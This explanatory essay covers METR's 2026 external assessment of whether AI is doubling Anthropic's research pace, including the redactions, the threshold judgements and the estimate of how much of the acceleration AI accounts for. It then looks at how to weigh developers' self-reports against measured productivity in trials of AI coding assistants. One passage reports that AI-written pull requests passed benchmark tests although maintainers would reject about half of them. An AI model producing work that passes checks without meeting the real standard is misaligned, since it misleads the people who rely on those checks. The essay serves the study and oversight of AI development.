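Anthropic's next risk report, from August 2026, put more emphasis on the pace of research. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code merged into Anthropic's production software, and that the company thought AI was making its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog commentary, says that the company still rated the risk from automated R&D as low, but less confidently, because models had saturated its best task-based tests.

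The private version of the report expressed less certainty. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says the private version's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true factor could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of the leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

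No method in use can distinguish 1.97 from 2, and a reader who sees only "less than two" might picture 1.3. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not. The answer therefore again depended on the judgement of a few informed people, although they now had measurements to consider.

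### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR staff examined whether AI was accelerating research at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) estimates that this took the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that they also used employee surveys. METR did not try the unreleased models.

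The main published estimate comes from benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many tests into one scale, and Anthropic has its own version, AECI. METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores had risen since October 2025 with their rise between March 2024 and October 2025. If scores used to rise by 10 points a year and now rise by 19, the pace is 1.9 times as fast.

| Comparison | Pace relative to the earlier period |
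|---|---|
| Anthropic's models on AECI | 1.9x (95% confidence interval 1.5x to 2.8x) |
| The same with other analysis choices | 1.1x to 2.9x |
| Models from all developers | 1.4x |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2x, but 1.3x or 3x would not surprise it |

The interval in the first row excludes an unchanged pace, so the data are good evidence of some acceleration if one accepts METR's main analysis. But the interval extends well above and below 2, so it is too wide to establish whether Anthropic has reached the threshold. The interval in the second row includes the uncertainty that the first leaves out, and its lower end corresponds to hardly any acceleration.

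METR offers two explanations for the smaller figure in the third row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, or the company may tune its models to benchmarks less than others do. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that including the latest unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7x, in an earlier system card, to 1.9x. He thinks one could still argue from public models alone that there was a single jump when Mythos appeared and otherwise no change of pace.

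These measurements avoid the weaknesses of self-reports because a benchmark score does not depend on how staff feel about AI. However, the index covers well-specified tasks with clear answers, and METR is unsure how far it reflects ability in messier work. Anthropic's models are also starting to saturate the benchmarks, which makes further progress harder to measure.

In the interviews, according to Brinsa, researchers explained to METR what the internal numbers meant, which an outsider could easily get wrong. They also described how far AI had got in their own work. METR concludes that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, but researchers told it of "signs of life" suggesting that this could change soon. People who train models every day are well placed to say whether an agent has completed a particular job without help,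 but METR can't yet check their suggestion that AI could soon do more.

Interviewers can also interpret answers to fit their expectations. Mowshowitz says that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, which is somewhat reassuring.

### Dividing the credit without a control group

Anthropic changed in many ways besides its use of AI between the two periods METR compared, so the faster trend doesn't establish that AI caused the acceleration. METR guesses that AI accounts for a majority of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain.

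The 1.9x estimate, for example, is an increase of 0.9 over the old pace. If AI accounts for 80% of that increase, or 0.72, then without AI Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.18 times its old pace. If AI accounts for only half, the figure is 1.45. The policy requires only that automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of a doubling, not all of it. Either share could meet that condition, so the exact percentage matters less than whether the total has reached 2.

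METR's published reasoning largely consists of ruling out other causes. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and it had data on headcount. It thinks other factors probably played a part in late 2025, as Anthropic did in its August report. But ruling out some causes doesn't show that AI caused the rest of the acceleration. Researchers might have found an unusually good method that they would have found even without AI, or the earlier period might have been unusually slow, which METR lists among the ways it could be wrong.

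Cotra tries to connect the trend with what staff say. Her calculation starts from the assumption that better algorithms and more computing power both contribute to progress. If each contributes half and computing power keeps growing as before, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace:

½ × 1 + ½ × 3 = 2

Improving algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. In the simple model Cotra uses, the speed of improvement rises with the square root of the work, so tripling the speed takes nine times as much work. She starts from a range of roughly four to nine times as much work, then raises it to about ten because new improvements get harder to find. She writes that this "lines up surprisingly well" with the 12x that staff informally report.

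The agreement only weakly supports either number. Run backwards without the final adjustment, the simple model converts 12x into an overall pace of about 2.2x. In METR's 2025 trial, developers believed they were working about 1.5 times as fast as they actually were. If Anthropic's staff overestimate by the same factor, their true gain is 8x and the overall pace is about 1.9x. An error the size of the one METR observed is therefore enough to move the result across the threshold. Different assumptions about computing power or how quickly good ideas run out would move it further.

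Anthropic could measure part of the effect by randomly choosing which research teams get a new internal model first, but this would not show how fast the company would progress without any AI.

### What readers can't check

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so. Anthropic said it aimed to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of the kinds of evidence it could not describe, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

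The redactions make the 80% figure the hardest to assess. Readers can weigh the benchmark estimate against the alternatives METR published, but Cotra notes that the reasons for crediting AI are redacted. METR also did not publish separate figures for the stages of model training, which might have shown whether progress sped up most where staff use AI most. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's researchers are uncertain about it too. Publishing everything might therefore not settle the question, but other researchers could then propose interpretations that METR missed.

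For now, readers have to rely on METR's judgement more than METR considers ideal. METR is funded by donations and took no payment from Anthropic, though it accepted free use of the company's models. One member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. It is hard to say how the planned sale would affect the company's statements, because rapid progress may attract investors but crossing a safety threshold invites scrutiny.

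On November 10, five days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic told investors in a stock market filing that it had met the threshold. Zinner quotes the company as relying on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had stated in its system card for Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold, though with some uncertainty. The two statements are compatible because the policy allows Anthropic to act on a doubling it expects. Waiting for proof would also be risky, since faster research shows up in benchmarks only after it has produced a model. But Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when, and forecasts for future models are among the evidence that METR saw but could not describe.

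## How much weight interviews can bear against measured outcomes

METR's judgement of Anthropic combined benchmark scores with interviews, and the two broadly agreed. In research on coding assistants, developers' reports often disagree with researchers' measurements and are usually more favourable. Wittig and colleagues quantified this in a 2026 review of 45 papers. For the 27 papers explicitly about productivity, they recorded whether each of the 167 results favoured AI. The table groups these results in two ways, by what researchers measured and by how they reported it.

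| Kind of result | Number | Positive | Neutral or mixed | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' perceptions | 90 | 71% | 22% | 7% |
| Objective measurements | 77 | 55% | 31% | 14% |
| Loosely reported tendencies | 54 | 82% | 6% | 13% |
| Shares of respondents | 37 | 57% | 43% | 0% |
| Statistically tested results | 76 | 54% | 33% | 13% |

Much of the gap between the 82% of described tendencies and the 54% of tested results that favoured AI may come from the coding rules rather than from loose reporting. Where a paper reported a statistical test, Wittig and colleagues coded the direction by whether the result was significant. Where it gave shares of respondents, they took the largest group, or coded "mixed" if two groups were within five percentage points. Where it only described a tendency, they accepted the description. So a small trial in which AI saved 15% of the time without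 reaching significance counts as neutral, while an interview study that describes participants as feeling faster counts as positive. Negative results make up 13% of both categories. When neutral and mixed results are left out, 86% of the tendencies and 80% of the tested results favoured AI, a gap of six points.

The difference between perceptions and measurements is better supported. Among results that were either for or against AI, 91% of perceptions favoured it, compared with 79% of measurements. But this doesn't show that developers misjudge their own work, because the two figures cover different mixtures of studies and outcomes. One paper may have asked developers how fast they felt, while another may have measured how long pull requests waited for review. The reviewers also counted several results from the same paper separately, so they call their statistical comparisons exploratory.

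### Questions with no room for harm

Some survey questions can't show a negative effect. Wittig and colleagues give the example "My productivity is improved using the AI tool". A developer who disagrees may have noticed no change or may have been slowed down, and the researchers can't tell which. This may be one reason none of the 37 results based on shares of respondents was negative.

Questions about time have the same defect. In *Beyond the Commit*, the survey of engineers at the bank BNY Mellon, the answers about weekly time savings ran from "No time savings" to "2+ hours per week". *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (Vukovic, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) presents productivity gains on a scale from 0% to 100%. Of the roughly 45 people who answered the question, 44 reported a gain of at least 25%.

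Suppose an assistant saves 50 developers an hour a week each, makes no difference to 30, and slows another 20 by two hours a week each. The average saving is six minutes a week. If the lowest answer on a survey is "no time savings", the 20 who lost time will choose it, and the survey will show an average saving of half an hour.

One-sided questions can't be the whole reason why surveys are so favourable to AI assistance. *Evolving with AI* let its 62 respondents answer anywhere from "significantly decreased" to "significantly increased", and 82% said their productivity had risen, while only two said it had fallen.

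### Whether the sources disagree at all

Developers' reports and measured outcomes can seem to conflict when they describe different things, so it helps to check for this before deciding which to trust. In a section titled "Different Sources Tell Different Stories", *Evolving with AI* compares software logs from 800 developers with its survey of 62. In the logs, AI users switched back to their code editor from other windows slightly more often each month, whereas 53% of survey respondents had noticed no change in how often they switched context. But the survey used a separate sample, and its question was about switching between tasks or thought processes. Someone who opens a browser more often to check an answer may still be on the same task, so the logs and the survey answers could both be accurate.

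Other conflicts disappear once we account for uncertainty in the measurements. In *Developer Productivity With and Without GitHub Copilot*, Stray, Brandtzæg and colleagues (2025) studied the technology division of a large Norwegian public agency. They found no statistically significant change in the commits of 25 developers after Copilot arrived, and contrast this with the developers' feeling that they were more productive. The lines these developers added each week rose from 188 to 200, while those added by 14 colleagues without Copilot fell from 80 to about 70. With so few people, the data can't distinguish a modest benefit from none, so they give little reason to disbelieve the developers.

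The logs were much more useful for showing that, a year before they had Copilot, the developers who adopted it were already committing more than twice as often as the others. Anyone who compared the two groups only afterwards could have attributed that existing difference to the tool.

Health researchers have faced conflicts between interviews and measured outcomes for longer than software researchers have. *Using quantitative and qualitative data in health services research* (Moffatt, White and colleagues, 2006) describes a trial in which 126 people over 60 got advice on claiming welfare benefits either immediately or six months later. Standard questionnaires on health and social life showed almost no effect. But in interviews with 25 participants, those who had received extra money described wide-ranging improvements, from being able to afford transport to "peace of mind". *The clinical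 and cost effectiveness of a Breathlessness Intervention Service* reports a similar mismatch in a trial with seriously ill patients.

Moffatt and colleagues investigated the conflict between their interview and questionnaire results instead of simply choosing one set. They checked whether each part of the study was sound, whether the interviewees resembled the other participants, whether more data would change the picture, whether the advice had worked as intended, and whether the questionnaires covered what people talked about in interviews. By the first follow-up interview after their assessment, 14% of those eligible for financial benefits had not started receiving them. The questionnaires also missed some of the gains that people described, such as being able to pay for help to stay independent. The results on physical health did not conflict, because the interviewees had not expected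 money to cure their chronic illnesses.

They conclude that researchers should treat the two kinds of data as complementary. This is good advice when the data concern different outcomes, as they mostly did here. It doesn't help when people estimate the same quantity that a trial measures. Becker and colleagues' developers thought AI had cut their time per issue by 20%, but the trial found a 19% increase. Unless the developers were thinking of larger versions of their issues, the two figures can't both be right.

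### Why measurement should usually win on speed

The usual argument for trusting measured times over developers' reports is that developers never see how the same task would have gone without AI, so they have to guess. A trial doesn't observe this for any single task either. It estimates the missing time only as an average over many tasks, so it can't show whether AI was to blame for one particular issue that took four hours. A developer who watched the agent go wrong may know more about that issue than the trial can show. But most employers and researchers want the average, which a trial can estimate better than developers can.

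The argument also relies on evidence that people estimate poorly. Participants in METR's 2025 trial overestimated AI's benefit, and those in GitHub's 2022 trial underestimated it. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* suggests that AI tools can exceed expectations on constrained, well-defined tasks, so the direction of the error may depend on the task. People also misjudge things they don't have to imagine, such as their own screen time. *Stress and Mood Associations With Smartphone Use in University Students* cites a meta-analysis in which fewer than 10% of people's screen-time estimates came within 5% of the time logged by their devices.

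Despite this record, people can report some kinds of time reliably. Phone use is hard to report because it consists of many short glances that nobody counts, whereas METR's developers wrote down their working time for each issue. Replacing their reported times with times from the recordings changed the estimated effect by only one percentage point. The developers misjudged how long they would have worked without AI, even though they reliably reported how long they had worked.

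Developers' opinions about AI can affect results even when the data come from clocks and logs, because developers choose which tasks to submit, how hard to try and when to give up. Removing self-reports doesn't make the results agree either. Murphy-Hill and colleagues cite studies based on subscription data or software logs in which AI increased merged pull requests by anything from a few percent to over 60%.

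The weakest premise is that the measured outcome is the one that matters. SWE-bench Verified is a set of programming problems taken from real projects, with automatic tests to check the solutions. According to METR's *Notes*, a page of short research updates, open-source maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written pull requests that passed those tests. Here expert opinion corrected an automatic measurement. The maintainers were well placed to judge because they could read the finished code and didn't have to imagine anything.

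The argument supports trusting a trial's measurements over participants' estimates of the average effect only when the data are sound and the trial measures an outcome that people agree is important.

### What only participants know

Often only the participants can say whether the data are sound. In METR's second trial, developers were keeping some tasks out of the experiment, so the estimate would have been misleading even if every recorded time had been accurate. The results contained no record of the tasks that were never submitted. METR says it came to distrust its figures because of "participant feedback and surveys".

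Interviews can expose other problems in the same way. If a control participant consults a chatbot on their own phone, the editor's logs won't record it, but the participant may admit it if there is no penalty. Developers can explain that a task took longer because they wrote tests they would otherwise have skipped. They can also mention drawbacks and benefits that the researchers had not thought to measure.

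It is consistent to believe developers who say they withheld their best AI tasks while doubting the same developers when they say AI makes them ten times as fast, because the two statements require different knowledge. One METR participant reported holding back issues that would take 20 hours without AI and two hours with it. The participant knows whether they left those issues out, but the 20 hours is an estimate of work that never happened, and people get such estimates wrong. The report is therefore good evidence that the trial missed some tasks but poor evidence of how much time AI would have saved on them.

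TFD's reanalysis used participants' reports only to establish that tasks and developers were missing from the data, and used recorded times to estimate how large the missing time savings were.

More seriously, people who like AI have a motive to explain away results that make it look bad. This is less likely for METR's participants, because they described what they were withholding while they were still taking part. Researchers can have similar motives. Wittig and colleagues found 44 factors that the 27 productivity papers discussed as possible influences on their results. Becker and colleagues' paper, one of the few to find that AI slowed people down, accounted for 21 of these factors, and 12 papers discussed none. One paper can't establish a pattern, but researchers may well question participants more closely when a result surprises them. If so, flaws in trials with welcome results are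 more likely to go unnoticed.

### What each kind of claim needs

How much an interview should count therefore depends on the claim that someone wants to support with it.

| Kind of claim | Example | What a participant can establish | What else is needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the effect | "AI saves me a fifth of my time" | What the participant believes | A fair comparison with measured outcomes |
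| Mechanism | "I lost time because the agent ignored our conventions" | That this happened on a particular task | Recordings to show how often, and a trial that varies the suspected cause |
| Validity of the design | "I kept some tasks out of the study" | That the flaw exists | A count of how many tasks or people it affected |
| Experience of the work | "It felt like less effort" | How the work felt to that person | A representative sample, and a control group if the claim is that AI changed the experience |

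In METR's 2025 trial, developers' estimates of their speed conflicted with the measured result, and the measurement's known flaws were too small to explain the gap, so readers should trust the measurement over the estimates. In METR's second trial, developers described a flaw in how tasks entered the data. Their reports are reason enough to reject the measured estimate, even though nobody knows what should replace it.

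Developers' claims about causes are the easiest to overrate, because a good explanation can be persuasive whether or not it is correct. A developer may truthfully report that the agent ignored a convention and wrongly conclude that this is why the week went badly. To test that explanation, researchers could give the agent a written list of the project's conventions on a random half of the tasks and see whether those tasks take less time than the rest.

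People also describe their own experience more reliably than someone else's. In *Discrepancies between qualitative and quantitative evaluation of randomised controlled trial results*, Tonkin-Crine, Anthierens and colleagues (2016) compared interviews and questionnaires from a trial that aimed to reduce unnecessary antibiotics. Doctors thought a blood test helped convince patients they didn't need a prescription, but patients tended to see the test as something for the doctor, and many said they would have trusted the decision without it. Similarly, developers can say whether an assistant made their code easier to write, but researchers should ask reviewers whether it was easier to review.

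### What eleven interviews added at a bank

Interviews can also change what researchers decide to measure. *Beyond the Commit* is based on a survey with 2,989 responses (2,898 in one passage of the paper) and interviews with 11 developers and managers. Most survey respondents liked GitHub Copilot and reported saving less than an hour a week. Among the 2,754 who answered both questions, the correlation between satisfaction and time saved was only 0.34, so either answer accounts for about 12% of the variation in the other. More than 100 people reported saving over two hours a week but were neutral or dissatisfied.

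Since both answers are self-reports, this is no contest between opinion and measurement. It shows that satisfaction and time saved are different things, but two multiple-choice questions can't reveal what else people care about. The researchers therefore asked their interviewees what productivity means when working with AI, and grouped the answers into six factors:

- whether developers can solve problems without asking colleagues or searching elsewhere
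- how frustrating and mentally demanding the work is
- how quickly and how well they complete tasks
- how easy the code is for others to review
- whether developers build up technical expertise
- whether they feel that the code is their own

A sense of ownership over code may save developers time months later. One developer explained that if you wrote most of a program yourself, "you'd know exactly where the issue is" when it fails in use. An experiment that stops timing when the code is finished would miss any such saving. The interview doesn't show that AI-assisted code takes longer to repair, but it gives researchers a reason to measure repair times. Shen and Tamkin's quiz similarly measured part of what the interviewees meant by expertise.

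Eleven people are enough to show that a definition leaves something out, because a single convincing example can do that, but they are too few to rank the six factors or to say how many of the bank's engineers have lost expertise. The interviewers may have prompted some of the answers about speed, because they mentioned measures from earlier research and asked for comments. They are less likely to have prompted the two long-term factors, which they did not find in earlier studies.

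The same interviews contain claims of very different strength. One developer said that writing tests used to take a day and now took an hour, which is another guess about the size of an effect. A manager said that improving existing code is 70% to 80% reading and 10% to 20% writing. If AI halved the writing time and changed nothing else, the whole job would take at most 10% less time. This could help explain why so many engineers reported small savings, and researchers could check the manager's figures against screen recordings without asking anyone to imagine working without AI.

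### Testing an interview finding

Interviews vary in quality as much as experiments do, and researchers have developed ways to make them more trustworthy. A simple one is to ask about particular events, because those accounts can be checked. A recording could disprove "The agent kept adding a constant that doesn't exist", but "AI makes me more productive" is too general to check. *Evolving with AI* asked respondents to write down a specific example of how AI had affected their work. People tend to choose memorable examples, so their answers show what can happen but are weak evidence of how often it does.

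How far an interview answer can be trusted also depends on how the question was worded. METR asked whether AI "pushed you to go bigger", which suggests an answer, whereas a developer asked "What did you do differently on this task?" can say that nothing changed. Readers can judge the wording only if researchers publish their questions.

Researchers should also look for people whose experience contradicts the emerging theme, and revise the theme to account for them. Moffatt and colleagues did this, calling it deviant case analysis. At the Norwegian agency, Stray and colleagues interviewed both developers who had taken up Copilot and developers who had not. One developer said his team had already designed away most of its repetitive code, so a tool for writing such code seemed unnecessary. His account suggests that how much repetitive work Copilot saves depends on how much of it a team still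 has. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* includes survey comments that could mislead if only one side were quoted. One participant had become less cautious about checking AI's output over six months, while another was spending more time on whether code was correct, maintainable and secure.

The people interviewed may also not be representative of everyone in a trial. *The acceptability and impact of a randomised controlled trial*, a companion paper on the welfare advice trial, acknowledges that people willing to be interviewed may have had more positive views. In the antibiotics trial, 87% of the interviewed patients who could have had the blood test had received it, compared with 38% of all such patients. The researchers had sought out people with experience of the test, which was sensible for learning about it but made the interviews a poor guide to patients' average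 satisfaction.

Having a second person code the transcripts guards against relying on one researcher's interpretation. In a study by Tonkin-Crine and colleagues, three analysts independently judged whether findings from different sources agreed. All three gave the same answer for 33 of 39 findings, and they settled the other six by discussion.

The strongest safeguard is to finish the interviews and their analysis before anyone knows the trial's results. Once researchers know that AI slowed people down, they may notice complaints about waiting and overlook praise. The protocol *Psychological Outcomes following a nurse-led Preventative Psychological Intervention for critically ill patients* schedules the interview analysis first for this reason, and to generate hypotheses to test against the outcomes. *From Framework to Toolkit* (2026) cautions that a team that merely has no results yet has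 taken fewer precautions than one that deliberately avoids seeing them.

Researchers who interview participants before the analysis can't seek out those with the most extreme results. *Study protocol for a process evaluation of a cluster randomised controlled trial*, on prescribing in Irish general practices, addresses this with a plan to interview at least one doctor from every practice. Researchers running a trial with 16 developers could likewise interview all of them before the analysis, then interview those with unusual results again and report the second round separately.

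### What one report of "faster" is worth

A finding can pass all of these tests and still say little about the size or direction of an effect. Suppose that AI speeds up half of all developers and slows down the other half. Of those it speeds up, 90% say "faster" when asked, and so do 70% of those it slows down. The other answers are all "slower". Among 200 developers, 90 people who really are faster and 70 who really are slower will then give the same answer. The probability that a developer who says "faster" has been sped up is

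90 ÷ (90 + 70) = 56%

If 90% of developers who were faster with AI say they were faster, and 70% of those who were not faster say the same, then hearing "faster" from a developer raises the probability that it is true from 50% to only about 56%. The answer is weak evidence, even though most developers who were faster answer correctly, because developers say "faster" only about 1.3 times as often when it is true as when it is false.

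When most people lean towards one answer regardless of the truth, the rarer answer is more informative. Of the 40 developers who say "slower", 30 were slowed down and 10 were sped up, so a developer who says "slower" has a 75% chance of being right.

An admission of breaking the rules can be even stronger evidence. Suppose 10% of a control group secretly used AI, half of them admit it when asked, and 1% of those who didn't use it mistakenly say they did. An admission then raises the probability that the person used AI from 10% to about 85%, because people who didn't use it rarely say they did.

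Surveying more people helps less than one might expect. With the rates in the example, 70% of developers would say "faster" if AI had slowed everyone down, and 90% would if it had sped everyone up. If 80% say "faster", the estimate is therefore that AI sped up half of them. With 100 respondents, the 80% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, so the estimate of half has a margin of about 40 points.

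With 5,000 respondents that margin shrinks to about 6 points, but only if the rates of 90% and 70% are right. If they were 95% and 75%, the same survey would imply that AI had sped up only a quarter of the developers. Researchers can learn these rates only from trials that both survey developers and measure the effect of AI.
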